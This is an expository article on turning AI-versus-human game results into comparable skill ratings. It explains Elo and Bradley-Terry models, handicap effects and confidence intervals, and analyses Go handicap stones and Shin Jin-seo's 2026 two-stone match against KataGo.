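# Turning contests between AI and humans into comparable measures of skill

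## How results become ratings, and what unequal conditions change

A rating is a number for a competitor's strength, scaled so that the difference between two competitors' ratings predicts the score between them. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) describes the best-known system, which Elo devised. The US Chess Federation has used it since 1960 and FIDE, the international chess federation, since 1970. It can rate any competitors who meet in pairs, and *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (Ismail, 2023) lists football, college rankings, dating apps and large language models among its later uses.

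Contests between AI systems and people are hard to rate because the two sides often compete on unequal terms. A chess program may start without one of its knights to give its human opponent a chance, or a model and a programmer may work on the same problem with different amounts of time or computing power. If a program beats an expert despite such a handicap, the score alone leaves the program's strength uncertain by hundreds of rating points, because of the equation behind the ratings.

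### From pairwise results to a scale

The equation comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone was studying how people tell two sensations apart. He supposed that each stimulus produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around an average, following the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that a person picks whichever impression happens to be stronger at the time. Put players in place of stimuli and the same picture holds: each player has good days and bad ones, and the better performance on the day wins. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the whole family of such models in one line:

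P(A beats B) = F(strength of A − strength of B)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two strengths are equal. Thurstone took F from the normal curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used the logistic curve in 1952, as the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had in 1929. In the logistic version, the odds that A beats B are γ(A) to γ(B), where γ is a competitor's strength, expressed as a positive number. A therefore beats B with probability γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B)), so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four.

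The usual chess formula is this Bradley-Terry model on a logarithmic scale, as Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, shows. Write each strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, and the probability becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's, and E is A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. Equal ratings give an E of 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91, which is ten times B's expected score.

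The 400 in the Elo formula is mostly arbitrary. Elo used the normal curve and set the standard deviation of one player's performances at 200 points, the traditional width of a chess class. Under that assumption, a 200-point lead gives odds of 3.17 to 1. A logistic curve with odds of ten to one at 400 points gives almost the same odds at 200 points, since the square root of ten is 3.16.

In practice the normal and logistic curves yield nearly identical estimates, according to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021). They agree closely for evenly matched players but less so in the tails, where one player is much stronger. At a 600-point gap, the normal curve gives the stronger player odds of 58 to 1 and the logistic curve 31 to 1. Labelle's *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (2021) shows the same disagreement with three players. If A scores 80 percent against B, and B scores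 80 percent against C, then A should score 94.1 percent against C on the logistic curve and 95.4 percent on the normal one. Elo thought that 100-game matches would be too short to tell the curves apart and that it might take 1,000 games. The difference matters little for two grandmasters, but it matters more for a program far above every human opponent, because all of its results fall in the tail.

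The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention. Elo placed the strong club player at 2000, most national masters between 2200 and 2400, and contenders for the world championship above 2600. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating is 2882.

After a game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change (FIDE uses 10 for its top players). The rating of a player who keeps scoring above expectation rises until the expected score matches the actual score.

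### Performance ratings

A running rating blends many events. To measure one event by itself, chess players use a performance rating: the rating at which the score a player actually made would have been the expected score. Turning the formula round gives it directly. If p is the share of points scored,

performance rating = average rating of the opponents + 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

In Ismail's example, a player wins one game and draws another against opponents averaging 2700. The player's 75 percent score adds 191 points to that average, giving a performance rating of 2891. Ismail also proves that the performance rating is the rating at which the actual score is most probable, though in this example that probability is only 0.42. Averaging the opponents' ratings is a shortcut that Elo accepted when the ratings spanned no more than about 600 points. For wider spans, one has to find the rating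 at which the expected scores for each game add up to the actual total.

The formula gives no finite rating for a perfect score, because p / (1 − p) is then infinite. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) "notionally" set the rating difference at 800 points in this case, so one win and five straight wins against a 2700 player both give a performance rating of 3500. Ismail instead proposes the rating at which a player would have a 75 percent chance of winning every game. One win then gives 2891, three give 3099 and five give 3191. More wins sensibly give a higher rating, but the exact numbers depend on the choice of 75 percent.

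Running ratings have a milder form of the same problem. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points in 2025 by winning all 11 of his games in weak tournaments, where his strongest opponent was rated 2250. FIDE was counting any rating gap above 400 points as 400. At that gap, the expected score in its table is 0.92 per game, so each win earned 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 points. Since October 2025, FIDE has used the true gap for players rated 2650 and above. Beyond 735 points the expected score is 1, so a win adds nothing. That seems right, because wins over far weaker opponents carry almost no information about how strong the winner is.

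### A term for the conditions

The same fact explains why handicaps are attractive in contests with machines. A program that wins every even game has no finite performance rating. If it starts without a knight, it may lose some games, and the formula can then give a finite rating. But the handicap's value in rating points is a second unknown.

Chess already has a small everyday example of an unequal condition, the first move. White moves first and scores better. Elo put the advantage at about 50 rating points. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, went through some 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or higher and found White scoring 0.041 points per game more than the formula predicts; adding 35 points to White's rating removes the excess. Statisticians treat home advantage in sport likewise, as Cattelan describes, by adding a term inside the curve.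 Call that term the condition effect, c:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + c)/400))

For White, c is about +35. For a side that gives up a piece, c is negative and much larger.

The advantage of playing White is easy to measure because everyone plays both colours. If d is A's skill advantage over B and c is the advantage of having White, A's score depends on d + c with White and d − c with Black. Half the difference between these two quantities is c, and half their sum is d. Contests with a handicap seldom have this symmetry, because the human hardly ever gives the AI the same handicap in return.

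Suppose a program starts without one of its knights against opponents rated 2500 and scores 64 percent. Under the formula, that score corresponds to a 100-point rating advantage, so the program's performance rating at those odds is 2600. (FIDE's table, which follows the normal curve, gives 102 points.) The 100 points are d + c, the skill difference plus the condition effect. If a knight is worth 300 rating points, then c is −300, d is 400, and the program's level in even games is 2900. If a knight is worth 600, d is 700 and the level is 3200. A program at 2900 would be roughly as strong as Carlsen at his peak, while one at 3200 would score about 86 percent against him.

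Playing more games at knight odds cannot separate d from c, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the probability of every result unchanged. Varying the opponents does not help either. The program should score more against players rated 2300, but c affects those games too, so they still give only the program's rating minus the value of a knight. Finding the break-even handicap, at which each side scores 50 percent, has the same limit. If that handicap is a knight, it shows that the skill gap equals one knight. Labelle notes that players in the mid-nineteenth century described strength this way, by the odds a person needed against a master. This is a good scale, but its unit is the knight, and converting it to rating points requires knowing how many points a knight is worth.

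Elo said explicitly that theory does not supply that rate. He wanted to find it by experiment, in matches of at least 30 games each. Equally rated players would play on level terms and then with each side giving odds in turn, and unequal players would then play with and without odds. The rate can also come from a player who competes under both conditions. Suppose a grandmaster whose ordinary rating is 2800 gives a knight to the same 2500-rated opponents and scores 36 percent. His sum is −100 and his d is 300, so giving the knight lowered his performance by 400 points, which puts the program's level at 3000.

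That last step is valid only if giving up a knight weakens the program as much as it weakened the grandmaster. A contest can be designed to include bridging games, but if a program wins nearly every even game, calibration has to rely on weaker players. This is true of Leela, a chess program that plays strong humans at piece odds.

### What the conversion takes for granted

Every method so far gives each competitor one number. This implies what Cattelan calls strong stochastic transitivity: if A is the favourite against B, and B against C, then A must be at least as big a favourite against C as in either of those pairings. This fails in games where some strategies counter others. Lin imagines a player rated 1500 who keeps losing to one rated 1300 because the weaker player's strategy counters his, even though the formula gives him an expected score of 76 percent. His rating accurately summarises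 his results against the field but predicts this pairing poorly.

A program can even lack a single rating by design. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which takes its opponent's rating as an input and is meant to play at that level. In an online test, 2,412 people played 7,483 fast games against several programs. The best version of Allie stayed within 49 points of its opponents' strength on average, across a range from 1000 to 2600. Its performance rating is therefore low against beginners and high against grandmasters, and a rating calculated from all its games would mostly reflect which opponents it played.

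The formula also applies the same curve to everyone, which works fairly well within one population of human players. Elo compared actual with expected scores for 1,514 entrants in three US Open tournaments, and 68.7 percent of the deviations fell within one standard deviation, close to the 68.2 percent the normal curve predicts. In Berg's much larger sample, however, human underdogs score higher than the formula predicts, and the difference grows as the rating gap widens. His regression predicts that a 2400 player with White against Carlsen, rated 2872, would score like a 2573 player, though he warns that Carlsen's rating lies at the extreme end of the data.

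Chess engines show the opposite pattern. In nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2900, the favourites did better than the formula predicts. Berg's regression gives an engine rated 3400, playing White against one rated 3200, an expected score of about 86 percent instead of 76, as if its lead were 119 points larger. Part of the human pattern may come from errors in the players' ratings. Labelle points out, for Go, that such errors flatten the observed curve, because some of a large apparent gap is luck. They cannot produce the engines' steeper curve. So a 200-point gap on an engine list may well not be equivalent to a 200-point gap between two people, and a chain of results from humans to engines switches from one curve to the other at some point.

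The most important assumption for handicaps is that c is the same at every skill level, and it looks false for chess material. Labelle fitted a curve to a grandmaster's estimates and a few matches played at odds. On that curve, a pawn is worth about 116 points to players rated around 1500, 230 around 2200 and 375 around 2700. He says he fitted it as best he could, and the exact values are not reliable, but it is plausible that a pawn is worth more to stronger players because they waste less of an advantage.

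The calculated rating also depends on the playing level at which the handicap is valued. Suppose the hypothetical program had given a pawn instead of a knight, and had again scored 64 percent against 2500-rated opponents. Valuing the pawn at the opponents' level gives 308 points and puts the program near 2910. Valuing it halfway between the two sides' levels, as Labelle does when he estimates draws between unequal players, gives about 393 points and a rating near 2990. Few reports would think to mention this choice, yet it changes the rating by about 80 points even for a pawn, the smallest material handicap in chess. For a knight handicap and a program beyond the range of any human match, the curve has to be extrapolated well past its data.

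Last, the competitors must form one connected group. Cattelan gives the example of two studies in which tasters only say which of two drinks they prefer. The studies can be combined only if at least one drink appears in both. Otherwise, the best drink in one study might be worse than the worst in the other, and the data would not show it. The same problem arises in chess. The engine ratings that Berg used come from games between programs, while Carlsen's rating comes from games between people. Games on equal terms show that engines are far stronger than Carlsen, but subtracting his 2872 from an engine's 3400 does not measure how much stronger. Competitors who have played in both groups can connect them, but if there is only one, any error in that competitor's results shifts one entire group up or down relative to the other.

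### How wide the answer is

Even the sum d + c is uncertain when there are few games. If each game is a win or a loss, the observed score over n games has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the probability of a win. For a score of 64 percent over 25 games, the standard error is 0.096. Taking 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95 percent interval from 45 to 83 percent.

To get an interval for the rating difference, convert each end separately with 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). Converting only the middle and attaching a symmetric margin is a common shortcut and slightly wrong, since the curve stretches the upper end more than the lower. For a score of 64 percent:

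| Games | 95% interval for the score | Interval for d + c, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% to 83% | −34 to +273 |
| 100 | 55% to 73% | +32 to +176 |
| 1,000 | 61% to 67% | +78 to +123 |

A program that scores 64 percent over 25 games may still be the weaker side at the odds played. The width of the confidence interval around its score shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

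Lopsided scores give less precise rating estimates than even ones. The standard error in rating points is roughly 174 / √(n × p(1 − p)), where n is the number of games and p is the fraction of points scored. For 100 games, that comes to 35 points at an even score and 80 points at 95 percent. A handicap that brings the score close to even therefore gives the most precise estimate per game of the skill gap and the handicap's effect combined, which is an argument for using handicaps despite the problems they cause afterwards.

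An older table by Elo gives a standard deviation of 2.24 game points for 20 games between equals, which is correct, but it also gives 63 rating points, which is too narrow for estimating skill from results. Elo got 63 by dividing 283 points, the standard deviation of the performance difference in a single game, by the square root of 20. That would be right if one could observe how much better one side played in each game, but one observes only who won. Converting the 2.24 game points through the rating curve gives about 78 rating points.

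Draws narrow the interval. A 64 percent score made up mostly of draws with a few wins varies less from match to match than one made up of 16 wins and 9 losses. If half the games are draws, the 25-game interval for d + c shrinks to between +9 and +207. Draws are common. Berg finds that equally rated humans draw 35 to 55 percent of their games and equally rated engines 46 to 84 percent. Computing the spread from the actual wins, draws and losses accounts for this effect.

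The two-standard-error rule fails for scores near 0 or 100 percent. For 24 points out of 25, it gives an upper end above 100 percent. Wilson's interval, a standard correction for small samples, avoids this. For a clean sweep of n games, the exact lower limit is the win probability that would make n straight wins a one-in-twenty event, which is 0.05^(1/n). For three wins that is 37 percent, or −94 rating points, so a 3–0 result is compatible with the winner being the weaker side. For ten wins it is 74 percent, or +183 rating points. This is Ismail's method with his 75 percent replaced by 5, which turns his estimate into a lower limit. A clean sweep gives no upper limit.

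These intervals account only for chance in the game results. They leave out error in the opponents' ratings, and they assume the games are independent, which 25 games against one tired grandmaster are not.

With a handicap, the uncertainty in c also widens the margin on the program's level. Suppose the best outside evidence puts the value of a knight at 450 points, give or take 150. The invented program's level in even games is then 3050. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so after 25 games, with a margin of about 142 on the sum, the margin on that level is about 207 points. After 1,000 games, the margin on the sum has fallen to 22, but the margin on the level is still 152. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about the knight's value, which another thousand games against the program would not reduce.

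## Handicap stones in Go: how a handicap is calibrated between humans

Amateur Go players give each other handicaps at every level of skill, so the value of a handicap can be estimated from games between people. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and whoever encloses more territory wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets extra points at the end, called komi. Komi is 6.5 points under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules, with the half point preventing draws.

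Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner, climb to 1 kyu, and continue from 1 dan to 9 dan. The gap between two players' ranks is supposed to equal the handicap that makes their game even. With a gap of one rank, the weaker player takes Black and White gets no komi. With a gap of two, Black places two stones before White's first move, and each further rank adds a stone, up to nine stones. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), which describes a version of Go without turns, points out that a gap in chess ratings does not correspond to a handicap in this way.

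### Why n stones are worth n minus one half

The usual names for these handicaps overstate them by half a stone. antti (2020) explains why in *Table*, a post on a Go teaching site. Suppose Black passes on the first move of an even game with a komi of 6.5. White now has both the first move and the komi. To swap the players' original roles exactly, White must give Black 13 points, 6.5 to cancel White's komi and 6.5 as komi for Black. A move at the start is therefore worth 13 points, twice the komi.

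A "one-stone" handicap only removes the komi, so it is worth half a move, or 6.5 points. A two-stone handicap also gives Black one extra move, since Black would have had the first move anyway. In general, a handicap of n stones is worth n − 1 extra moves plus the missing komi, or n − ½ moves in total. This means that two one-stone handicaps are worth less than one two-stone handicap. If B is even with A when taking Black without komi, and C is even with B on the same terms, then A is 13 points better than C, but a two-stone handicap would give C 19.5 points.

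KataGo, an open-source Go program, estimates the final margin as well as each side's chance of winning. For each handicap, antti looked for the komi at which KataGo considered the game even. The last two columns divide that komi by the two possible counts of stones:

| Stones | Fair komi | Points per stone, counting n − ½ | Points per stone, counting n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5 | 14.3 | 10.8 |
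| 3 | 35 | 14.0 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 64 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 79.5 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| 7 | 92 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 108 | 14.4 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 122.5 | 14.4 | 13.6 |

If a handicap of n stones is counted as n − ½ stones, the value per stone is nearly constant at a little over 14 points, which supports the half-stone rule. The points added by each extra stone vary more, from 12.5 to 16.5. The fourth stone adds the most, probably because it takes the last empty corner.

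The figures for large handicaps are less reliable. KataGo first estimated that White was 110.7 points behind at nine stones without komi, yet when White received 110 points, it still estimated that Black was clearly favored. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* shows the same inconsistency, with KataGo's estimated margin at nine stones changing by only two points when White loses six points of komi. A commenter on antti's post notes that KataGo had little training on such positions. Another cites a 1969 book in which professionals valued nine stones at about 140 points.

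### The handicap term in rating systems

The European Go Federation puts 1 dan at a rating of 2100 and spaces the ranks 100 points apart. Its European Go Database includes handicap games because they help keep ratings in line with ranks. The rating system reduces the rating gap by 100 × (H − ½), where H is the number of handicap stones, and then predicts the result as if the game were even.

These rating points are not Elo points. Under the formula that the federation adopted in 2021, as coded in skillratings, an open-source library, the odds that A beats B are

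((3300 − B's rating) / (3300 − A's rating))^7

The database's example of a handicap game has a player rated 1850 taking five stones from one rated 2400. Without stones, the stronger player's odds would be (1450/900)^7, or 28 to 1. To predict the result with five stones, the formula adds 450 points to the weaker player's rating, making it 2300. The odds fall to (1000/900)^7, about 2.1 to 1, so the weaker player should win 32 percent of the time. If he wins, his rating rises by 17 points to 1867, and his opponent's falls to about 2393. The formula used before 2021 gave him a 25 percent chance and would have raised his rating to 1875. Five stones are really a handicap of 4.5 stones, and in this pairing they are worth 452 Elo points, or about 100 per stone.

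The handicap term is more a definition than a measurement. The system assumes that two stones are worth 150 points whenever it rates a two-stone game, so its ratings are not a clean test of that assumption. Dave de Vos, the Dutch player whose analysis led to the new formula, had not yet studied the handicap games when he criticised the old formula in *Revised European go ratings*. De Vos, who posts on Go forums as gennan, reports in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (gennan, 2020) that the 2021 revision left the treatment of handicaps mostly unchanged.

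Rating systems also differ in how much weight they give handicap games. The French system multiplies their weight by 1 − H/10, where H is the number of handicap stones, so a five-stone game counts half as much as an even game. De Vos gave them full weight in his revised system because they connect players far apart in strength who would otherwise have few informative games.

The American Go Association (AGA) measures ratings in ranks and uses the normal curve. Its program, BayRate, converts stones and komi into an equivalent rating adjustment. A test file for the program, *test-game.cpp* (Waldron, 2010), sets this adjustment at H − 0.1 × komi for H stones when H is two or more, and at 0.5 − 0.1 × komi otherwise. Two stones without komi are therefore worth two ranks, compared with one and a half in Europe. The curve's standard deviation is 1.04 ranks, so a player one rank stronger should win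 83 percent of even games, whatever the players' level.

The file also contains a disabled version with finer numbers, in which a point of komi is worth 0.0757 ranks. That makes a rank worth 13.2 points, close to antti's 13. The spread grows from 1.14 ranks at two stones to 1.44 at nine, so results become less predictable as the handicap grows. That seems more realistic to me than a fixed spread, though a two-stone handicap still counts as two ranks.

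Recording the komi separately matters because the system makes no distinction between zero stones and one, as the American Go Association's *Qualifications for Rated Games* explains. Organisers also do not always aim for an even game. The American Go Association's tournament rules (2009) set the default handicap at one stone fewer than the rounded rating gap, with a maximum of nine. The handicap on a tournament record may therefore be well short of the break-even handicap.

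Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* accounts for changes in players' strength by estimating every player's rating on every date together, so a later result can change the estimate of how strong an opponent was earlier. Ordinary Elo never revises past ratings. On 2.3 million even games from KGS, an online Go server, Coulom's method picked the winner 55.8 percent of the time, against 55.1 percent for Elo.

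The method has no handicap term. Coulom tested it only on even games with a komi of 6.5 and listed handicap and komi as future work. A fixed term for these conditions would be easy to add because the underlying model is Bradley-Terry, but the right size for that term depends on who is playing.

### What handicap games show

Raw win rates are a misleading measure of a handicap's effect, because players take handicaps only when they are weaker. *Estimating the Handicap Effect in the Go Game* (Mori, 2016) avoids this problem by using the cut-offs between ranks. A 1 dan plays an even game against the weakest 1 dan but gives up komi against the strongest 1 kyu. Those two opponents are almost equally strong, so a jump in the results at the boundary should come from the handicap.

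Mori applied this to 895,050 KGS games between 47,348 players. To convert his percentages to Elo points, the table assumes that each drop in White's win rate is centred on 50 percent:

| Change in handicap | Drop in White's win rate, percentage points | Approximate Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Komi removed | 25 to 30 | 177 to 215 |
| Second stone | 30 to 45 | 215 to 337 |
| Third stone | 20 to 30 | 141 to 215 |

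The fourth stone's effect was between 20 and 50 percentage points, with too few games for a more precise estimate. The second stone has a larger effect than removing komi, as the half-stone rule predicts, but the third has a smaller effect than the second, when the rule predicts they would be equal. Mori suggests that the third stone changes less because White can still take an empty corner in both two-stone and three-stone games.

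White also won more often as the handicap grew. A player two ranks weaker gets only one and a half stones, and this half-stone shortfall explains part of White's advantage. But the shortfall is the same at two stones as at nine, so it cannot explain why the advantage grows. KGS's *Rating System Math* subtracts one rank from White for every stone and says the relationship is probably not linear beyond a few stones.

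### A stone is worth more to stronger players

Mori's estimates pool players of all ranks. The change with skill shows up in even games between neighbouring ranks, because one rank is meant to equal one full stone. The European formulas give the weaker player these chances:

| Weaker player | Chance against one rank higher, old formula | Chance, 2021 formula | One stone in Elo points, 2021 formula |
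|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 38% | 44% | 39 |
| 10 kyu | 34% | 42% | 57 |
| 1 dan | 27% | 35% | 106 |
| 5 dan | 22% | 28% | 162 |
| 7 dan | 19% | 22% | 222 |

A handicap stone is worth nearly six times as many Elo points at 7 dan as at 20 kyu. It is worth about 14 points on the board at every level, but weaker players often make mistakes that lose far more than that, so they waste more of the advantage, as they do with an extra pawn in chess.

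A rough model treats the final margin as the handicap in points plus normally distributed noise. Under this model, the 2021 formula implies noise with a standard deviation of about 100 points per game at 20 kyu, 37 at 1 dan and 18 at 7 dan. For KataGo, the same model gives 7 to 9 points, based on the win rates in *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*. KataGo puts Black's chance of winning at 76.3 percent with a komi of 0.5, and at 98.2 percent with the same komi and two handicap stones. These win rates are the program's own estimates, not results counted from games.

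The federation's curve is based on game results. De Vos found that the old formula's expected odds were about twice the observed odds, and the new formula fits the results more closely. In the forum thread *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI*, Elom0 (2022) quotes federation statistics in which 6 dans win 24.7 percent of games against 7 dans, compared with 25.4 percent under the 2021 formula. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) gave a steeper estimate, with the weaker player's chance at about 20 percent at 5 dan and approaching 50 percent at 30 kyu.

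Errors in players' ratings may flatten this curve too. If a fifth of the games that look like 200-point mismatches are really between equals, the weaker player's true 12.5 percent chance of winning appears as 20 percent. A participant in the discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* raised this objection, then simulated the random drift in ratings and found its effect negligible. Consistently misrated players could still distort the results at large rating gaps, which matter most for a program much stronger than its opponents.

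Other estimates also show a stone's Elo value rising with playing strength, though they disagree on the numbers. Labelle collected several in the *Elo Win Probability Calculator*. KGS uses 148 Elo points per stone up to 5 kyu and 226 from 2 dan. The server IGS implies only about 50, with a median player around 4 kyu. The AGA's constant value comes to about 270, which Labelle considers clearly too high for weak players. For professionals he gets 302, based on a statistic that one point of komi changes Black's win rate by 3.1 percentage points. He calls scaling this up to a 14-point stone "bold extrapolation".

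### Where the scale runs out

Professional ranks can't be used to calibrate handicaps, because they no longer correspond to a number of stones. According to a poster in Elom0's 2022 thread, each professional rank in Japan was once worth half a handicap stone, and later a third. Around 2002, Japan dropped the tournament that decided promotions, which ended the link between rank and handicap. The European Go Database provisionally gives a 1 dan professional a starting rating of 2700 and adds 30 points per rank, up to 2940 for 9 dan.

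De Vos notes that the list of the world's top players based on Coulom's method ranks them by relative success and does not map to Go ranks. Amateur ranks also vary by country. The Australian Go Association's *aga rating system* describes its middle dan ranks as about one stone stronger than Japanese ones and one to two stones weaker than European ones.

Handicap games between professionals could provide the calibration, but the thread contains only scattered examples. Seo Bong-soo, a veteran Korean professional, has said he is two stones behind his country's best, and Elom0 thinks Seo's handicap games support this. In a mixed tournament in 2019, male amateurs received 6.5 points from male professionals instead of giving them komi, a handicap equivalent to one full stone. Neither example includes nearly enough games to fit a curve.

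The 2021 formula still extends into this range. Its ceiling of 3300 corresponds to 13 dan, which gennan takes to be roughly perfect play. He places a world champion at about 10 dan and the best programs at about 12, but these placements are assumptions. The curve that converts ratings to Elo becomes very steep near the ceiling. Two stones add 150 rating points at any level, but those 150 points equal 162 Elo points for a 1 dan and 843 for a player rated 3000.

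Forum posts give much lower figures of 150 Elo points for playing without komi and 450 for a two-stone handicap. The first is an estimate by gennan. A poster called jlt repeated it in Elom0's thread, though he did not know where it came from. He tripled it to get the second figure, since a two-stone handicap is worth one and a half stones and playing without komi is worth half a stone. He noted that 450 roughly matched the 400-point gap between the top men and top women, whom Elom0 had guessed to be two stones apart. Another poster objected that this mixed different rating scales. Labelle's 302 points per stone also gives about 450 for a two-stone handicap, but only by extrapolating from the komi statistic. KataGo's 98.2 percent corresponds to about 695 points.

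Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-rated player, played KataGo at a two-stone handicap in July 2026. If two players win equally often at that handicap, the weaker one would win about one even game in 14 according to the forum figure, or one in 129 according to the European formula at a rating of 3000.

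## Shin Jin-seo against KataGo at two stones, July 2026

Shin won the match 2–1. He resigned the first game on 17 July, won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and won the third by 11.5 points on 21 July. His win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

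The Hankyung Media Group hosted the match and the Korea Baduk Association ran it, ten years after the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol on even terms. Shin chose the handicap himself and explained why in 이 (2026), *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, a preview on the Korean news site Insight. He thought an even game against today's programs was impossible to win, expected to be the favourite at three stones, and considered two worth trying. He earned 50 million won per game and another 50 million per win, about $170,000 in total, plus a car for winning at least twice.

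### The conditions

| | Shin | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Handicap | Two stones | Half a point of komi |
| Time | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move | 20 seconds a move, no overall limit |
| Thinking on the opponent's time | Allowed | Switched off |
| Hardware | None | Four RTX 3090 graphics cards, 96 GB of memory in total |
| Handicap mode | Not applicable | Probably off |

The handicap stones and the time limits are the best-supported details. 이 reported them before the match, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap, repeats them for the third game. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which also draws on Yonhap, describes the hardware. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

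The half-point figure for komi comes from Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed after the match. Yonhap's figure for Shin's starting lead supports this. It was 18.5 points, and a normal komi of 6.5 would have cut it to about 12.5.

It is harder to establish whether KataGo was playing in handicap mode. KataGo searches by simulating continuations, called playouts. As Morse describes it, the developers trained KataGo partly on games where one copy had many more playouts than the other, for example 800 against 50. The copy with more playouts learned aggressive moves that its opponent could not search deeply enough to refute. In handicap mode, KataGo chooses moves as if it had that advantage, which puts more pressure on a weaker player.

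Morse told Lantz that some of these features were "tuned down a little bit" for the match. The sponsors may turn on both handicap mode and thinking on Shin's time next year, which also suggests that both were off this year. But in the first game's opening, KataGo made a strange approach to a corner from three spaces away, which made Morse suspect that handicap mode was on. KataGo's search has a small random element, so it could have chosen the move without that mode, but he considers this astoundingly unlikely. 이's list of conditions does not mention the mode. Handicap mode was probably off, at least in the second and third games.

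### The three games

Shin told interviewers that KataGo's odd opening move in the first game unsettled him. He took it as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of playing the best moves, so he played too defensively and then, to make up for it, too aggressively. KataGo's estimate of his winning chances started at 99 percent, began to fall after move 70 and was below 50 percent by move 102. He resigned after 245 moves.

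Shin had spent more than a month preparing his plan for the second game, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*. He steered the game into a joseki, a known opening sequence, that ran to move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less space to catch up. Morse points out that KataGo's search treats such a sequence as a hard problem for the opponent, even though Shin had memorised the answers, many of them from KataGo itself. The program is free to download, so Shin could study it in a way he could study few human opponents. He later survived a fight in the centre, where his estimated chances of winning fell to 89 percent, and won after 290 moves.

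The third game had no big fight. KataGo changed its opening. Shin built a large framework across the top and centre from move 80 and turned it into territory. The game lasted 221 moves, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026).

Neither win used the weakness that researchers had found by training programs to exploit KataGo. Morse says KataGo's developers have since patched the best-known version of that weakness.

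### What two wins in three games support

Let p be Shin's chance of winning a game under these conditions, assumed to be the same in all three games. His chance of winning at least two is 3p² − 2p³, which equals 2.5 percent when p is 9.4 percent, the lower end of a 95 percent interval. His chance of winning at most two is 1 − p³, which equals 2.5 percent when p is 99.2 percent, the upper end. The match is therefore consistent with a winning chance anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, or from about −390 to +830 Elo points. Shin won two of the three games, which corresponds to +120.

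These figures include the condition effect, so one has to subtract the value of the two stones to get the skill difference. Estimates of that value at this level include 450 Elo points from a Go forum, about 695 from KataGo's own win rates and 843 from the European formula at a rating of 3000.

| Assumed value of two stones | KataGo's lead over Shin, best estimate | 95% interval | Shin's expected score in even games |
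|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 330 | −379 to +843 | 13% |
| 695 | 575 | −134 to +1,088 | 3.5% |
| 843 | 723 | +14 to +1,236 | 1.5% |

The condition effect also includes the time limits and the program's settings. The table does not give separate values for these, so it describes only Shin with five hours against KataGo with 20 seconds a move.

If two stones are worth 450 or 695 points, the match alone does not show that KataGo is the stronger player. The evidence that it is stronger comes from even games. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017, and programs have improved since.

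The calculation also assumes that p stayed constant, but Shin changed his approach after the first game. Counting only the last two games, both of which he won, would raise the exact lower limit from 9 percent to 16. But that would mean discarding his loss after seeing the result, and he might well have lost another game with the new approach.

### FineArt's games at two stones

The best comparison is with FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Any professional can challenge it on the Fox Go server and take two stones. Morse says it wins about 90 percent of these games, usually more against average professionals and perhaps slightly less against the very best, but he doesn't say how many games were played. According to 观察者网, the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo also called KataGo's earlier two-stone results against professionals overwhelming.

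A professional who wins 10 percent of games is 382 Elo points below even. Shin's two wins in three games put him 120 points above even, a difference of about 500 points. Chance could explain the difference, but 10 percent is only just inside the interval for Shin's win rate. A player with a 10 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three in one match in 36. With a 20 percent chance, the figure is about one in ten.

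The conditions also differed in many ways, most of which helped Shin:

- FineArt faces any professional who challenges it, while Shin is the world's top player by a wide margin.
- Fox games allow each side one minute a move. Shin had five hours to distribute as he liked, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move.
- Fox games are casual. Shin had a large prize at stake and a month of preparation.
- FineArt and KataGo are different programs, and FineArt's hardware and settings in these games are unknown.

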